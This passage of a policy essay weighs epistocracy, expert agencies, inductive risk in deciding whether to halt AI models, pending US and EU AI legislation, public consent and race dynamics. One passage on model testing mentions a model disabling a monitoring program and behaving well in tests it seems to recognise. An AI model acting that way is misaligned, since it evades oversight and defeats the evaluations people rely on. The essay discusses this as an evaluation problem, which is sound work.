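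In reply, Brennan grants for the sake of argument that no exam could satisfy everyone, but points out that voting ages, which democracies already accept, also exclude some competent people by drawing a line that reasonable people dispute. He thinks a good exam would be about as unjust as a voting age, while universal suffrage is about as unjust as enforcing the verdicts of incompetent juries. Mulligan goes further and argues that Estlund's objections also rule out democracy and every other plausible political arrangement. Estlund himself doubts that democratic arrangements as such can avoid ruling people against their will.

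The comparison with voting ages is weaker than Brennan suggests. Nearly everyone is excluded as a child and included as an adult, so the rule treats people much the same over a lifetime. An adult who kept failing a voting exam might never vote, and would have to live under laws made by people who had officially judged them unfit. Still, Brennan and Mulligan show that Estlund's requirement isn't an objection only to epistocracy. Defenders of democracy who use it must explain why equal votes come closer to satisfying it. The most promising explanation is probably that an equal vote doesn't require citizens to agree on whose judgment is better.

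### An unrepresentative group of experts

The demographic objection is that epistocracy would give more power to groups that are already advantaged, because they tend to have more political knowledge. One version holds that this is unjust in itself. Brennan replies by comparing epistocracy to requiring medical degrees for surgeons. He says that if a history of oppression keeps some groups out of medical school, the injustice lies in the oppression and not in the requirement. But nobody can choose to live under a different electorate the way patients can usually choose their surgeon.

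The other version concerns results. Knowledge may improve people's decisions while something that tends to accompany it makes them worse. The political theorists Sean Ingham and David Wiens describe this as selection bias. People rarely gain anything by learning about politics, so those who do learn may be unusual. Many are strong partisans, who are prone to accept evidence for their own side and find fault with other evidence. If partisanship harms their decisions enough, a test that selects for knowledge could select worse decision-makers.

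AI specialists could have a similar problem without being partisan. Pew found them far more likely than the public to expect AI to benefit them personally. A council of specialists might be excellent at judging whether a safeguard works but give too little thought to workers who expect to lose their jobs.

Gibbons (2022), in *Is Epistocracy Irrational?*, suggests as remedies that an epistocracy could select people for low bias as well as knowledge, and could give them power only in areas where such people have a good record of improving results. He adds that psychologists in the relevant experiments used a general test of political knowledge, so the biased "sophisticates" they identified might not pass a harder exam. Brennan, in *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?*, argues that some forms of epistocracy escape the demographic objection entirely, and that the objection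 to the rest depends on questionable empirical assumptions. The simulated oracle may be one that escapes, since its statisticians can change how much voters know while keeping the mix of race, sex and income the same.

AI specialists can show a good record of finding software flaws or predicting a model's performance, but not of preventing catastrophes. Gibbons's rule would therefore support giving them power over narrow technical questions but not over the largest question, how to prevent a catastrophe.

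Gibbons (2025), in *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?*, argues that the demographic objection also applies to democratic reforms. The people a reform would empower, like any other group, might have hidden attributes that cancel out their strengths. Supporters of extra votes for the young say that young people care more about the future, but immaturity could outweigh this. The same doubt applies to plans to put courts or central banks under more democratic control. Gibbons accepts the uncomfortable implication that the objection would once have weakened the claim that women's suffrage would produce better decisions, though not the claim that justice required it.

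If Gibbons is right, the demographic objection gives people reason to doubt that any transfer of power will improve decisions, but no reason to prefer democracy in general. It therefore tends to protect existing institutions, whether democratic or not. In a country that already has universal suffrage, it still counts against creating an epistocratic council. It is less clear what the objection protects in AI policy, where governments have only begun to create institutions.

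### What epistocracy might do to knowledge

Lucky objects that epistocrats treat knowledge as something that already exists, ready for the right people to use. Governments help produce that knowledge by paying for research, running censuses and deciding which records to keep. Changing who governs would therefore change what people know later, perhaps for the worse.

Lucky takes an example from Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*. A county child welfare office in Pennsylvania used an algorithm that searched government records to predict which children were at risk of abuse. Public benefits went only to poor families, so the government held far more records about them, and the algorithm flagged poor families too often while overlooking richer ones. The choice to limit benefits to the poor had unintentionally distorted the information available for child protection. Lucky infers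 that experts could decide better than voters in one area and still do worse overall if their decision distorted the evidence needed in another.

A council might also damage its own knowledge more directly. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* proposes a "necessary interlocutor" principle, under which people ought to take part in deliberations about their interests even if they are not the best judges of them. Delivery drivers managed by an algorithm may know about failures that never appear in a research paper. Politicians who don't need the drivers' votes have less reason to ask about those failures.

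Epistocrats can reply that Lucky shows only that such damage is possible, and Lucky concedes that somebody might design an epistocracy that avoids it. Elected politicians can damage knowledge too. Jeffrey, for example, criticizes a president-elect's choice of a climate change denier to run the US Environmental Protection Agency. And a council that can only veto laws does not control research budgets. But the objection does weaken the case for the experiments that Brennan, Porter and Gibbons favor, because a short trial would look like a success if epistocracy brought quick gains and then slowly degraded the evidence behind them.

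### Moral achievement and rule by AI

Even an epistocracy that made no mistakes might give a people too little opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement. Donahue (2025) raises this objection in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, which considers government by an AI that is more likely to make correct decisions than any humans, alone or together. He argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to such a system, but that this deeper one applies to epistocracy in all its forms. The achievement he has in mind is that of a people acting together, and he accepts that individuals could still live admirable lives.

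Britain's abolition of the slave trade, for example, was partly the public's own achievement, because campaigners spent decades persuading Parliament to enact it. If an infallible machine had ordered it, the enslaved would have benefited just as much, but the public would only have obeyed.

An epistocrat could answer that enslaved people would have had no reason to wait for the public to abolish slavery itself. The value of a people's moral record seems small beside the harm that bad decisions do to others, and a people that dies out can add nothing more to its record. Gibbons makes a related point in the 2025 paper, that almost all theories of democracy, including those that value it for its own sake, permit undemocratic procedures when these are necessary to prevent a sufficiently bad outcome. Donahue's objection is strongest against complete and permanent rule by the wise, and weaker against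 a veto council, because the public and its representatives would still have to propose, argue for and pass every good law.

### When the knowledgeable disagree

Disagreement among experts does little to weaken Brennan's argument. The competence principle requires competent decisions, not correct ones, and two careful jurors can reach different verdicts. An exam could therefore be worth having even if the people who passed it disagreed.

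Disagreement among experts is a more serious problem for the argument that giving them power produces better results. *Democracy or Decision-Making by Experts?*, an article from the London School of Economics, holds that whether to decide democratically or leave a decision to experts depends partly on whether anyone has expertise on the problem. AI researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction differ so widely that an expert council's decisions could depend heavily on who sat on it.

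Suppose 40 percent of the people qualified for the nine-member council would block a certain bill. If the members are drawn at random and decide by simple majority, they will block it about 27 percent of the time, even though most qualified people would let it pass. Requiring six votes to block a bill reduces this to about 10 percent. But under that rule, when 60 percent of qualified people would block a bill, the council does so only about 48 percent of the time. A larger council would reflect the views of qualified people more closely, but that would not help if those views were wrong or if qualified people disagreed about values.

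Specialists who disagree about catastrophe can still agree on other questions. If nearly all of them found that a bill's safety test did not measure what the sponsors thought it did, a council would have good grounds to send the bill back. It would have much weaker grounds for choosing between Amodei, who opposes a pause in AI development, and Lifland, who wants one, since both men would pass the exam.

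## The case for expert agencies under elected control

Most regulation of dangerous products already gives specialists a lot of power without giving them extra votes. A legislature decides, for example, that medicines must be safe and effective, and an agency of chemists and doctors decides which medicines qualify. Voters who dislike the results can elect people who will change the law. An epistocratic council could veto the legislature's laws, whereas an agency has only the powers the legislature gave it and can take away.

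### Christiano's division of labor

The philosopher Thomas Christiano defends this arrangement on democratic grounds in *The Rule of the Many* (1996) and *Rational Deliberation among Experts and Citizens* (2012). He thinks citizens should choose society's aims, including the trade-offs among them, while politicians, officials and specialists work out how to achieve them. Similarly, people who hire an architect decide how many bedrooms they want and how much they can spend, but don't need to know how to calculate the load on a beam. Voters could decide to accept slower AI progress in return for fewer cyberattacks, and leave engineers to choose the safeguards.

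The specialists might still pursue their own aims, or make mistakes that no voter could spot. Rather than expect voters to follow the science, Christiano relies partly on experts to check one another, in a profession open enough that a rival is likely to expose a careless or self-serving claim. He also relies on politicians and groups who understand the experts without being experts themselves. A senator's aide with a degree in economics can't build a climate model but can often tell whether climate modelers have answered an objection. Parties, unions, charities and newspapers employ people like this too. If there are enough of them, somebody should notice when the experts fail, even though nobody understands the whole subject.

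Congress depends heavily on such people. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984) that legislators do little routine inspection of agencies ("police patrols") and mostly wait for complaints from people whom an agency's decisions have hurt ("fire alarms"). Supervising an agency this way takes little effort when it makes many small mistakes. It is much less reassuring when the mistake might be a catastrophe, because the complaint would come too late.

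AI policy meets Christiano's conditions only in part. Specialists criticize one another in public, as Lifland did a day after Amodei's essay appeared, and many outside groups follow the subject closely. In September 2026, Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and others signed a letter to the Senate, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published (ARI, 2026). They wanted the government, not AI companies, to set binding safety standards. But they complained that neither the public nor lawmakers had any meaningful insight into what the newest models can do. Without that insight, the public and lawmakers could easily miss a failure.

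Senator Adam Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that he had spent four years learning about AI from experts, companies and researchers, and was not sure everyone in Congress had done the same. Christiano's conditions require only enough informed legislators and aides to catch a serious error, and nobody knows how many that is.

### Majone's case for insulation

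Giandomenico Majone, an Italian political scientist, argued in *Regulating Europe* (1996) that some agencies should be outside politicians' daily control, mainly to help governments keep their promises. Suppose a government promises low inflation. Once companies and unions have set prices and wages based on that promise, the government can gain by breaking it, because cheap credit shortly before an election brings a brief boom. Companies foresee this and raise prices anyway, so the country gets the inflation without the boom. The government does better if it hands control of interest rates to a central bank that it cannot instruct.

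Safety regulation can have the same problem. A minister who has promised strict reactor inspections may be tempted to keep a faulty plant running through a cold winter before an election. If AI companies expect ministers to relent whenever a popular model is at stake, they have less reason to spend on safeguards.

Majone thought that even expert agencies should be accountable. He wanted legislators to give them narrow, clear objectives, and agencies to publish their reasons and answer to the courts. He also thought that insulation from politics suited policies that could leave nearly everyone better off, while elected politicians should decide whether to take from one group to benefit another. Decisions about AI releases do not fit neatly into the first category, because a delay may protect a hospital from hackers but deprive a patient of a cure.

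Central banks are also unusually easy to judge. Statisticians publish inflation figures every month, and anyone can compare them with the target. A nuclear safety regulator is a closer model for AI because it tries to prevent disasters so rare that a quiet decade proves little. US law requires "adequate protection" of the public from nuclear accidents but doesn't set a numerical limit. In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that a reactor accident's risk of promptly killing a person living nearby should be no more than 0.1 percent of that person's risk of dying in other accidents. Physicists can estimate whether a reactor meets this goal, but physics can't determine whether the limit should be 0.1 percent or 1 percent. Commissioners appointed by presidents and confirmed by the Senate made that choice.

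### Why "safe enough" is a judgment about values

The main difficulty for Christiano and Majone is that specialists cannot easily do their part without making choices about aims. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Richard Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) is its classic statement. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

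An agency that has to decide whether an AI model is safe enough can also make two mistakes. It can halt a model that would have done no harm, which costs *C* in needless delay, or it can let through a model that causes a disaster, which costs *L*. Let *p* be the probability of disaster if the agency does nothing, and assume that a halt would prevent it. The expected cost of halting by mistake is (1 − *p*) × *C*, and the expected cost of failing to halt is *p* × *L*. Halting is therefore right when

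*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Suppose the agency's engineers put the probability of disaster at 4 percent. If a disaster would be 99 times as bad as a delay, the threshold for halting the model is 1/(1 + 99), or 1 percent, and the agency should halt it. If a disaster would be only 9 times as bad, the threshold rises to 10 percent and the agency should allow the model. Engineers who agree on every technical fact could therefore still disagree about whether to halt it. If they tell the minister only that the model is "unsafe", they have already decided how bad a disaster is compared with a delay, perhaps without noticing.

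Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, showed in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that such choices can arise long before scientists reach a conclusion. One of her examples is a study of whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer in rats. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and disagreed about how many showed tumors. When a slide is hard to classify, calling it cancerous increases the chance of needless regulation, while calling it benign increases the chance that a poison stays in use.

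People who test AI models have borderline cases too. A model might disable a monitoring program in one of 200 trials, apparently by accident, or behave perfectly in a test it seems to have recognized as one. The testers must decide how to count these results, and their decisions affect the 4 percent figure that politicians eventually see. Douglas thinks values may help decide how much evidence is enough, but must not take the place of evidence.

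The argument also bears on how independent an agency should be. The European Commission claimed in 2002 that EU agencies based their decisions on "purely technical evaluations". Fjørtoft (2023), in *Borders of Technocracy*, a dissertation on these agencies, rejects that as a general defense but accepts that neutral expertise can sometimes justify an agency's power. He argues that an agency needs more outside input about values when its evidence is more uncertain and its errors would do more damage. By that standard, a body that judges frontier AI models needs a great deal of outside input, while one that checks the accuracy of supermarket scales needs very little.

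### Leaving the threshold to politicians

Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher of probability (not the Jeffrey who proposed limited epistocracy), thought that scientists could avoid the problem by reporting probabilities and letting other people decide what to do. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), he replied to Rudner that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. The same hypothesis may matter to many people with different things at stake, so no single standard of evidence would suit them all. On this view, the engineers should report their 4 percent, and elected politicians should choose between the 1 percent and 10 percent thresholds.

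Rudner had anticipated this reply. He pointed out that a scientist who reports a probability of 4 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 4 percent, and could be wrong about that too. In *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013), the German philosopher Gregor Betz responded that experts can hedge their claims until no reasonable doubt remains, for example by giving a range or by saying only that they cannot rule something out. If there is practically no chance that the hedged claim is wrong, they no longer have to weigh the consequences of error.

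This works well when the whole range lies on one side of the threshold. A range of 2 to 7 percent means a halt if politicians have chosen a threshold of 1 percent, and a release if they have chosen 10 percent. But a range of 0.5 to 15 percent includes both thresholds, so somebody has to decide which end matters more. AI researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction are so far apart that a range covering most of them would include nearly any threshold a legislature might choose. The engineers could narrow the range by accepting a greater chance of being wrong, but that would bring back Rudner's problem. They could also follow Betz's approach and hedge every borderline test result, but that would widen the range further.

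Politicians may not want to set the acceptable level of risk either, or may set it badly. In 1958 Congress set a threshold of zero for food additives that cause cancer in people or animals. As chemists learned to detect ever smaller traces, the rule became hard to apply to pesticide residues in food. In 1996 Congress replaced it for pesticides with "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result". The Environmental Protection Agency has generally taken this to mean a lifetime cancer risk of about one in a million, so specialists ended up choosing the number.

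Jeffrey and Betz are right that experts should not hide a choice of threshold inside a technical finding. But a regulator makes hundreds of judgments about each model, and no legislature could make them all. A more realistic rule would require the agency to publish the ratio of *L* to *C* that it uses. Legislators who thought a ratio of 9 was too low would then at least know what to change.

### Three bills in Congress

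Congress now has three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones, but they differ in who would judge the danger. None would override stronger state laws, so a state legislature more worried about a disaster than Congress is could still demand more caution.

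Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act leaves the most to private specialists. Its current version contains no binding federal safety standards. An earlier version from July 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows how Congress might divide the work. It defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model would contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It treated developers' precautions as "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweighed that risk, given the probability and size of both. This test is close to the threshold calculation, but people outside Congress would have to fill in *C* and *L*.

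Those people would have been mostly private verifiers. Commerce Department officials would license them, and each of the largest developers would hire one. In a question-and-answer sheet, the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) argued for an earlier draft on the grounds that private organizations are more agile than a federal regulator. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supported the July text, wanted verifiers to compete and to be accountable for real-world outcomes, according to Capitol Releases.

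Competition between verifiers could also do harm. Two competent verifiers might both estimate a 4 percent chance of disaster and reach opposite verdicts because one used a threshold of 1 percent and the other 10 percent. A developer would have a reason to hire the one with the 10 percent threshold. Officials could refuse to license a verifier with lax methods, or revoke its license if it approved models that turned out to be too dangerous, but they would then be choosing the threshold themselves. The Commerce Secretary alone would have appointed the official in charge, a new Under Secretary. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the Senate has to confirm every other Under Secretary of Commerce.

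The July text also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive every order. These rules make a needless halt less likely and a missed disaster somewhat more likely, so Congress would have influenced the balance between the two errors without specifying a number.

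Schiff's MONITOR Act would shift the balance the other way by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If officials were undecided, the model would stay unreleased, whereas under a system of emergency orders it would stay in use. Congress would therefore be choosing delay in doubtful cases. Independent organizations would again do the verification, but the government would make the final decision on each release. Hashim and colleagues say that this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.

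The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, gives the most power to government specialists. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. The government would set safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Jacobs said in a statement from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), that no industry gets to police itself.

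The draft would also let CAISI, a federal AI center, require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. How fast a country should develop AI is mainly a question about aims, which on Christiano's view citizens and their representatives should answer. Supporters could reply that Congress would answer it by granting the power, but this reply would be more convincing if the law said what the limits were for and how much delay CAISI could impose for that purpose. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to take effect, though the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once.

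None of these bills follows Majone's model closely. The president can fire the Commerce Secretary at any time, so would have a great deal of influence over which AI models are blocked. That makes the regulator answerable to an elected politician, but gives companies little reason to believe the regulator will keep its word in an election year.

Congress could find it harder to regain control. Repealing a law normally requires the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so a president who liked how the Secretary used these powers could keep them in place with the support of just over a third of one chamber. A five-year expiry date would make the mandate easier to revoke, because the powers would end unless Congress and the president agreed to renew them.

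### The criticism of Europe's technical standards

Critics of the EU's AI Act say that lawmakers have handed political choices to technical bodies. Unver applies this criticism to technical standards, voluntary codes of conduct and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out systems under a regulator's supervision. In *Regulating AI without the people*, Alrawi (2025) argues more broadly that ordinary citizens had little access to the consultations on the Act, while industry groups such as DigitalEurope had noticeable influence, and that lawmakers often recast ethical concerns as technical issues.

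Defenders can answer that standards are an ordinary case of delegation. The elected European Parliament and ministers from national governments wrote the Act's legal duties. A standard describes only one way to fulfill them, and a company may choose another if it can show that it complies. A standard creates a presumption of compliance only after the Commission has accepted it and published a reference to it, and Parliament or any national government can formally object. If the standards neglect fundamental rights, the Commission can write its own specifications. Lawmakers could hardly set a suitable error rate for every medical scanner and hiring program, or amend the Act each time the technology changed.

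This is a good answer where the Act states a clear aim, but a weaker one where the Act leaves the aim open. Article 9, for example, requires that the remaining risk of a high-risk system be "judged to be acceptable", but does not say how many missed tumors or wrongly rejected job applicants would be acceptable. A standards committee may choose a figure, or it may tell each company to choose one and record its reasons, which moves the decision even further from voters. Parliament's right to object is of little use unless somebody notices that a line in a long technical document settles a political question. The EU's highest court made such lines somewhat easier to notice in 2024, when it ruled that the public interest required the Commission to disclose several such standards on toy safety.

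Unver and Alrawi both want citizens to participate more. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, questioned 29 European policymakers, researchers and other AI policy specialists over two rounds in 2024. The participants considered greater citizen participation desirable, but less probable and less feasible. They also broadly agreed that the Act's ability to keep up with technology would depend more on enforcement than on its technical details.

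Alrawi's main example supports them on enforcement. Dutch tax authorities used an algorithm that falsely flagged parents for child benefit fraud, and ordered Franciska Manuputty, a single mother, to repay €30,000. The Dutch data protection authority later found that the system had used nationality illegally. A better standard might not have helped her, since the tax authorities were already breaking the law. She needed somebody with power to listen to the complaints. Members of parliament, lawyers and journalists eventually exposed the scandal, and the government resigned over it in January 2021, years after many families had fallen into debt.

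## The case for letting the public decide

Even when a regulator answers to Congress, a handful of officials still choose how much danger everyone else must live with. Some defenders of democracy want the public to decide instead, and their main argument is about consent. People normally need others' permission before exposing them to grave danger, and a company that builds something it thinks could kill everyone has not obtained that permission.

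### Consent to a danger that everyone shares

A surgeon who knows that an operation kills one patient in twenty still needs the patient's agreement, because only the patient can say whether walking without pain is worth that risk. *The perpetual technological cage* applies a similar idea to superintelligence, AI that would far outperform all humans at nearly every intellectual task. It argues that unless people develop superintelligence under a global consensus, everyone will share the risks but not the benefits.

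AI risk differs from surgery because a patient can refuse an operation without affecting anyone else's, whereas nobody can opt out of a global catastrophe. If everyone had a veto, a single person could block any model, and a cancer patient hoping for a drug designed by AI could block any delay. Supporters of democratic control therefore replace individual permission with an equal say in a common decision. *The Right to AI* (2025) proposes a weaker requirement, that decisions affecting the public include input from the people affected. A company could meet that requirement by running a survey and ignoring the results.

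It is not obvious that everyone should have an equal say. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argued in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stake in it. Extinction would kill everyone, which supports equal votes. But a patient waiting for a cure has more to gain from fast progress than most people, and a truck driver whose job could be automated may have more to lose. Nobody could measure these stakes without first deciding how much a job matters compared with a cure, which is part of what people disagree about. With equal votes, at least nobody has to settle that in advance.

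Voters would not need to do any engineering. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which deals with AI in streets and other public spaces, would let residents set objectives, constraints and acceptable risks, and have experts work within those limits. Christiano divides the labor similarly, but he relies on ordinary elections for politicians to learn what citizens want. Elections are a poor way to learn what citizens want from AI because each vote also covers every other issue. For example, someone who votes for a party because of its tax policy has not necessarily accepted a 1 percent chance of disaster.

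If 60 percent of voters accepted the 1 percent risk in a separate vote on AI, the other 40 percent would have to bear it without having agreed to it. Brennan would add that the majority might have voted carelessly. The democratic reply is that everyone must bear either the risk or the delay, and that people who lose an equal vote have at least not had to accept that others' judgment counts for more than theirs. *Democratising AI* (2023) describes the aim as people accepting that the process was fair and well considered, even if they dislike the result. This is perceived legitimacy, which a clever advertising campaign might also produce.

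### Cremer and Kemp on the people who study extinction

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp worked at Oxford and Cambridge research centers that study human extinction. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that their own field gives risky advice because it is small and its most influential members share unusual moral views. They call this outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and identify three beliefs behind it:

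- Transhumanism is the view that there is value in humans developing into, or giving way to, beings with far longer and richer lives.
- Total utilitarianism is the view that people should maximize the total amount of well-being, so that adding happy people makes the world better.
- Strong longtermism is the view that, at least in some situations, people ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the very distant future.

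These beliefs can completely change a policy recommendation. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> people who could live in the future if humanity stays on Earth. Suppose a measure would reduce the chance of extinction by one in a million. It would save 8,000 lives on average if we count only the roughly 8 billion people alive today, but about 10 billion if we also count future people. Someone who accepts the second calculation could conclude that almost any sacrifice today is worthwhile. In the earlier calculation about halting a model, including future people in the loss *L* pushes the threshold so close to zero that an agency would have to halt nearly everything.

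The same outlook can also make people too eager to build. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose papers helped found the field, counted a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp point out that this definition puts a billion years of fair, sustainable life without major technical progress in the same category as nuclear extinction. A specialist who shared Bostrom's view might accept a considerable risk from AI now to avoid a ban that could become permanent.

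Cremer and Kemp argue that relying on one rare view is dangerous when nobody knows which moral theory is right, though they do not conclude that the techno-utopian beliefs are false. As evidence that the view is rare, they cite a survey in which 23.6 percent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broad family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They also cite a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association in which 90 percent of respondents were men. Their remedies include recruiting a wider range of people into the field, separating the study of how extinction could happen from the ethics of what would be lost, and using surveys and public deliberation to learn what people want from the far future. Experts could still reject the public's moral intuitions, but they would need strong arguments.

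One objection is that wide participation does not make estimates more accurate. If engineers put the chance of a disaster at 4 percent and a thousand people who have never studied the system guess 40 percent, averaging the two does not show how often the safeguards fail. This is correct, but it answers only part of the argument. Specialists know more than the public about the 4 percent, but that gives them no special right to decide whether 10<sup>16</sup> possible people should count. For the vague definitions and poor risk assessment that Cremer and Kemp criticize, though, the natural solution is better methods and more disciplines, not more laypeople.

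Another reply is that people can fear AI without holding unusual ethical views. A 1 percent chance of extinction within a few decades means about 80 million expected deaths among people already alive, which is terrible on almost any moral view. The criticism therefore applies less to someone who warns that AI could soon kill everyone than to someone who justifies a policy by the number of people who might live in other galaxies. Opening the field to more people could also introduce a different bias, because future people cannot join a panel or vote, and present voters may care too little about them.

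### Whether the public wants AGI at all

Most proposals for regulating AI assume it will be developed and focus on safeguards. In *AGI and Democracy* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal, a former adviser to President Biden, argue that democracies should first decide whether to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as a system that can match the median human at any cognitive task. They argue that a few people at a few companies are now making the choice of whether to build it for everyone, and they cite human cloning to show that societies can stop a technology if they want to.

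Lazar and Pascal think AGI calls for a vote before anyone builds it, because it could do more than any earlier invention to reshape economies, politics and communities. This demand may seem odd, since nobody held a referendum on the internet and a legislature that leaves an activity legal can ban it later. But if they are right about AGI's effects, a legislature that waits to react might act only when the change is hard to undo. Still, their question is difficult to put on a ballot, because developers improve models step by step and voters would need to know which step they were authorizing.

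Lazar and Pascal distinguish democratic inputs, such as the advice companies sometimes seek from the public, from democratic control. A developer that invites a thousand people to suggest rules for its chatbot still chooses the questions, and investors who have put in tens of billions of dollars will resist answers that reduce their returns. Lazar and Pascal want public oversight of the companies. They also want a well-funded public research program, so that private firms are not the only ones able to build advanced AI.

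They also doubt that making AGI safe would make it safe for democracy. If AGI could draft rules and run agencies better than people, officials would be tempted to let it, and later to let it set priorities too. Research on automation suggests that people who only supervise a machine often fail to step in when they should. A public that voted for AGI might therefore be voting to give up its own power. Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody should be free to sell themselves into slavery, because that would give up the freedom that justifies respecting their choices. By similar reasoning, no majority would have the right to approve a form of AI rule that later majorities could not end. Voters could approve AGI in stages and keep the power to withdraw it, but withdrawing it would become harder as hospitals and governments came to depend on it.

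### The Statement on Superintelligence as a double veto

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence at least until there is both "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and keep it under control. Either the public or scientists could therefore keep the ban in place by withholding support. Governments would not have to lift it even if both conditions were met.

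The statement does not name anyone to certify the scientific consensus. Governments could ask national academies, poll researchers or create an international panel like the one on climate change. Each method would require deciding whom to count, which is a problem because many machine-learning researchers work for the companies that want to build superintelligence. The size of the required majority matters as much. If nine in ten had to agree, slightly more than a tenth of the researchers could keep the ban in place indefinitely.

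Consensus is also slow. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, points out that Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, probably about 80 years before scientists reached anything like a consensus. Strict rules about evidence make scientific conclusions reliable but late. Waiting for consensus usually delays action against a danger, but under the statement it would delay the dangerous technology. The delay could be very long, because the most direct evidence about whether superintelligence is controllable would come from building it, which the ban would forbid. Researchers could study weaker systems, but some would doubt that the results applied to superintelligence.

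Public buy-in is no easier to certify. Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that 64 percent of respondents in the organizers' own polling agreed with the statement and 5 percent supported the status quo. This is evidence of support for a ban, but it does not establish what would count as buy-in for lifting one. A national referendum would be clearer than a poll, and a vote in parliament would be quicker, but either would express only one country's consent. "Buy-in" is also a looser word than "consent". Companies might win buy-in by promising everyone a share of the profits, which could be a fair bargain if people understood the risk, or by advertising that played the risk down.

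If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe but the public still refused it, the ban would remain, and people who might have been cured would die in the meantime. Under the consent argument, the public has the right to refuse because more than safety is at stake. People may not want a world in which nobody needs their work, even if no machine ever harms them. An advocate who cares only about results would find this right hard to accept.

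If the public were enthusiastic and the scientists were not, the statement would let specialists overrule a willing majority, which the consent argument alone does not support. The statement's defenders could reply that consent must be informed, which is impossible when specialists cannot agree how large the risk is, and that the majority would also be choosing for children and for the people who voted no. These are good reasons for caution, but they give specialists binding power, and they depend partly on how good the outcome is.

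The two conditions would probably influence each other, since many people would wait for the scientists before making up their minds. The public's veto would then matter mostly if superintelligence were safe but the public still didn't want it.

### The race as a stag hunt

A ban or a slowdown also has to survive competition. In September 2026 Amodei called for slower progress, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly agreed. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) that such agreement does not stop the race. They describe a race among companies inside a race between the United States and China. American companies and officials resist binding rules by saying China would win if the United States slowed down, so ending the race between states would also remove the companies'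 best excuse.

Landemore and Tang think both races are closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how many people treat them. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The stag hunt is based on a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them hold their positions. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and then the stag escapes. Every hunter would rather have the stag, but one who expects the others to leave will leave too. In AI, the stag is a slowdown long enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

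Some illustrative payoffs for one company show the difference:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

If the company thinks its rival will slow down with probability *q*, slowing down gives it 4*q* on average, and racing gives it 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*). Slowing down is better when *q* is above two-thirds. A company that puts *q* at 50 percent should race, but if inspections raise its estimate to 80 percent, it should slow down, even without the threat of a fine. This is why Landemore and Tang want an "assurance mechanism" rather than coercion.

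The more companies a slowdown involves, the harder it is for each to be confident that the others will comply. Six companies signed the White House accord in September. If one defector is enough to ruin the slowdown and each company decides independently, a company must be about 92 percent sure that each of its five rivals will comply to be two-thirds sure that they all will.

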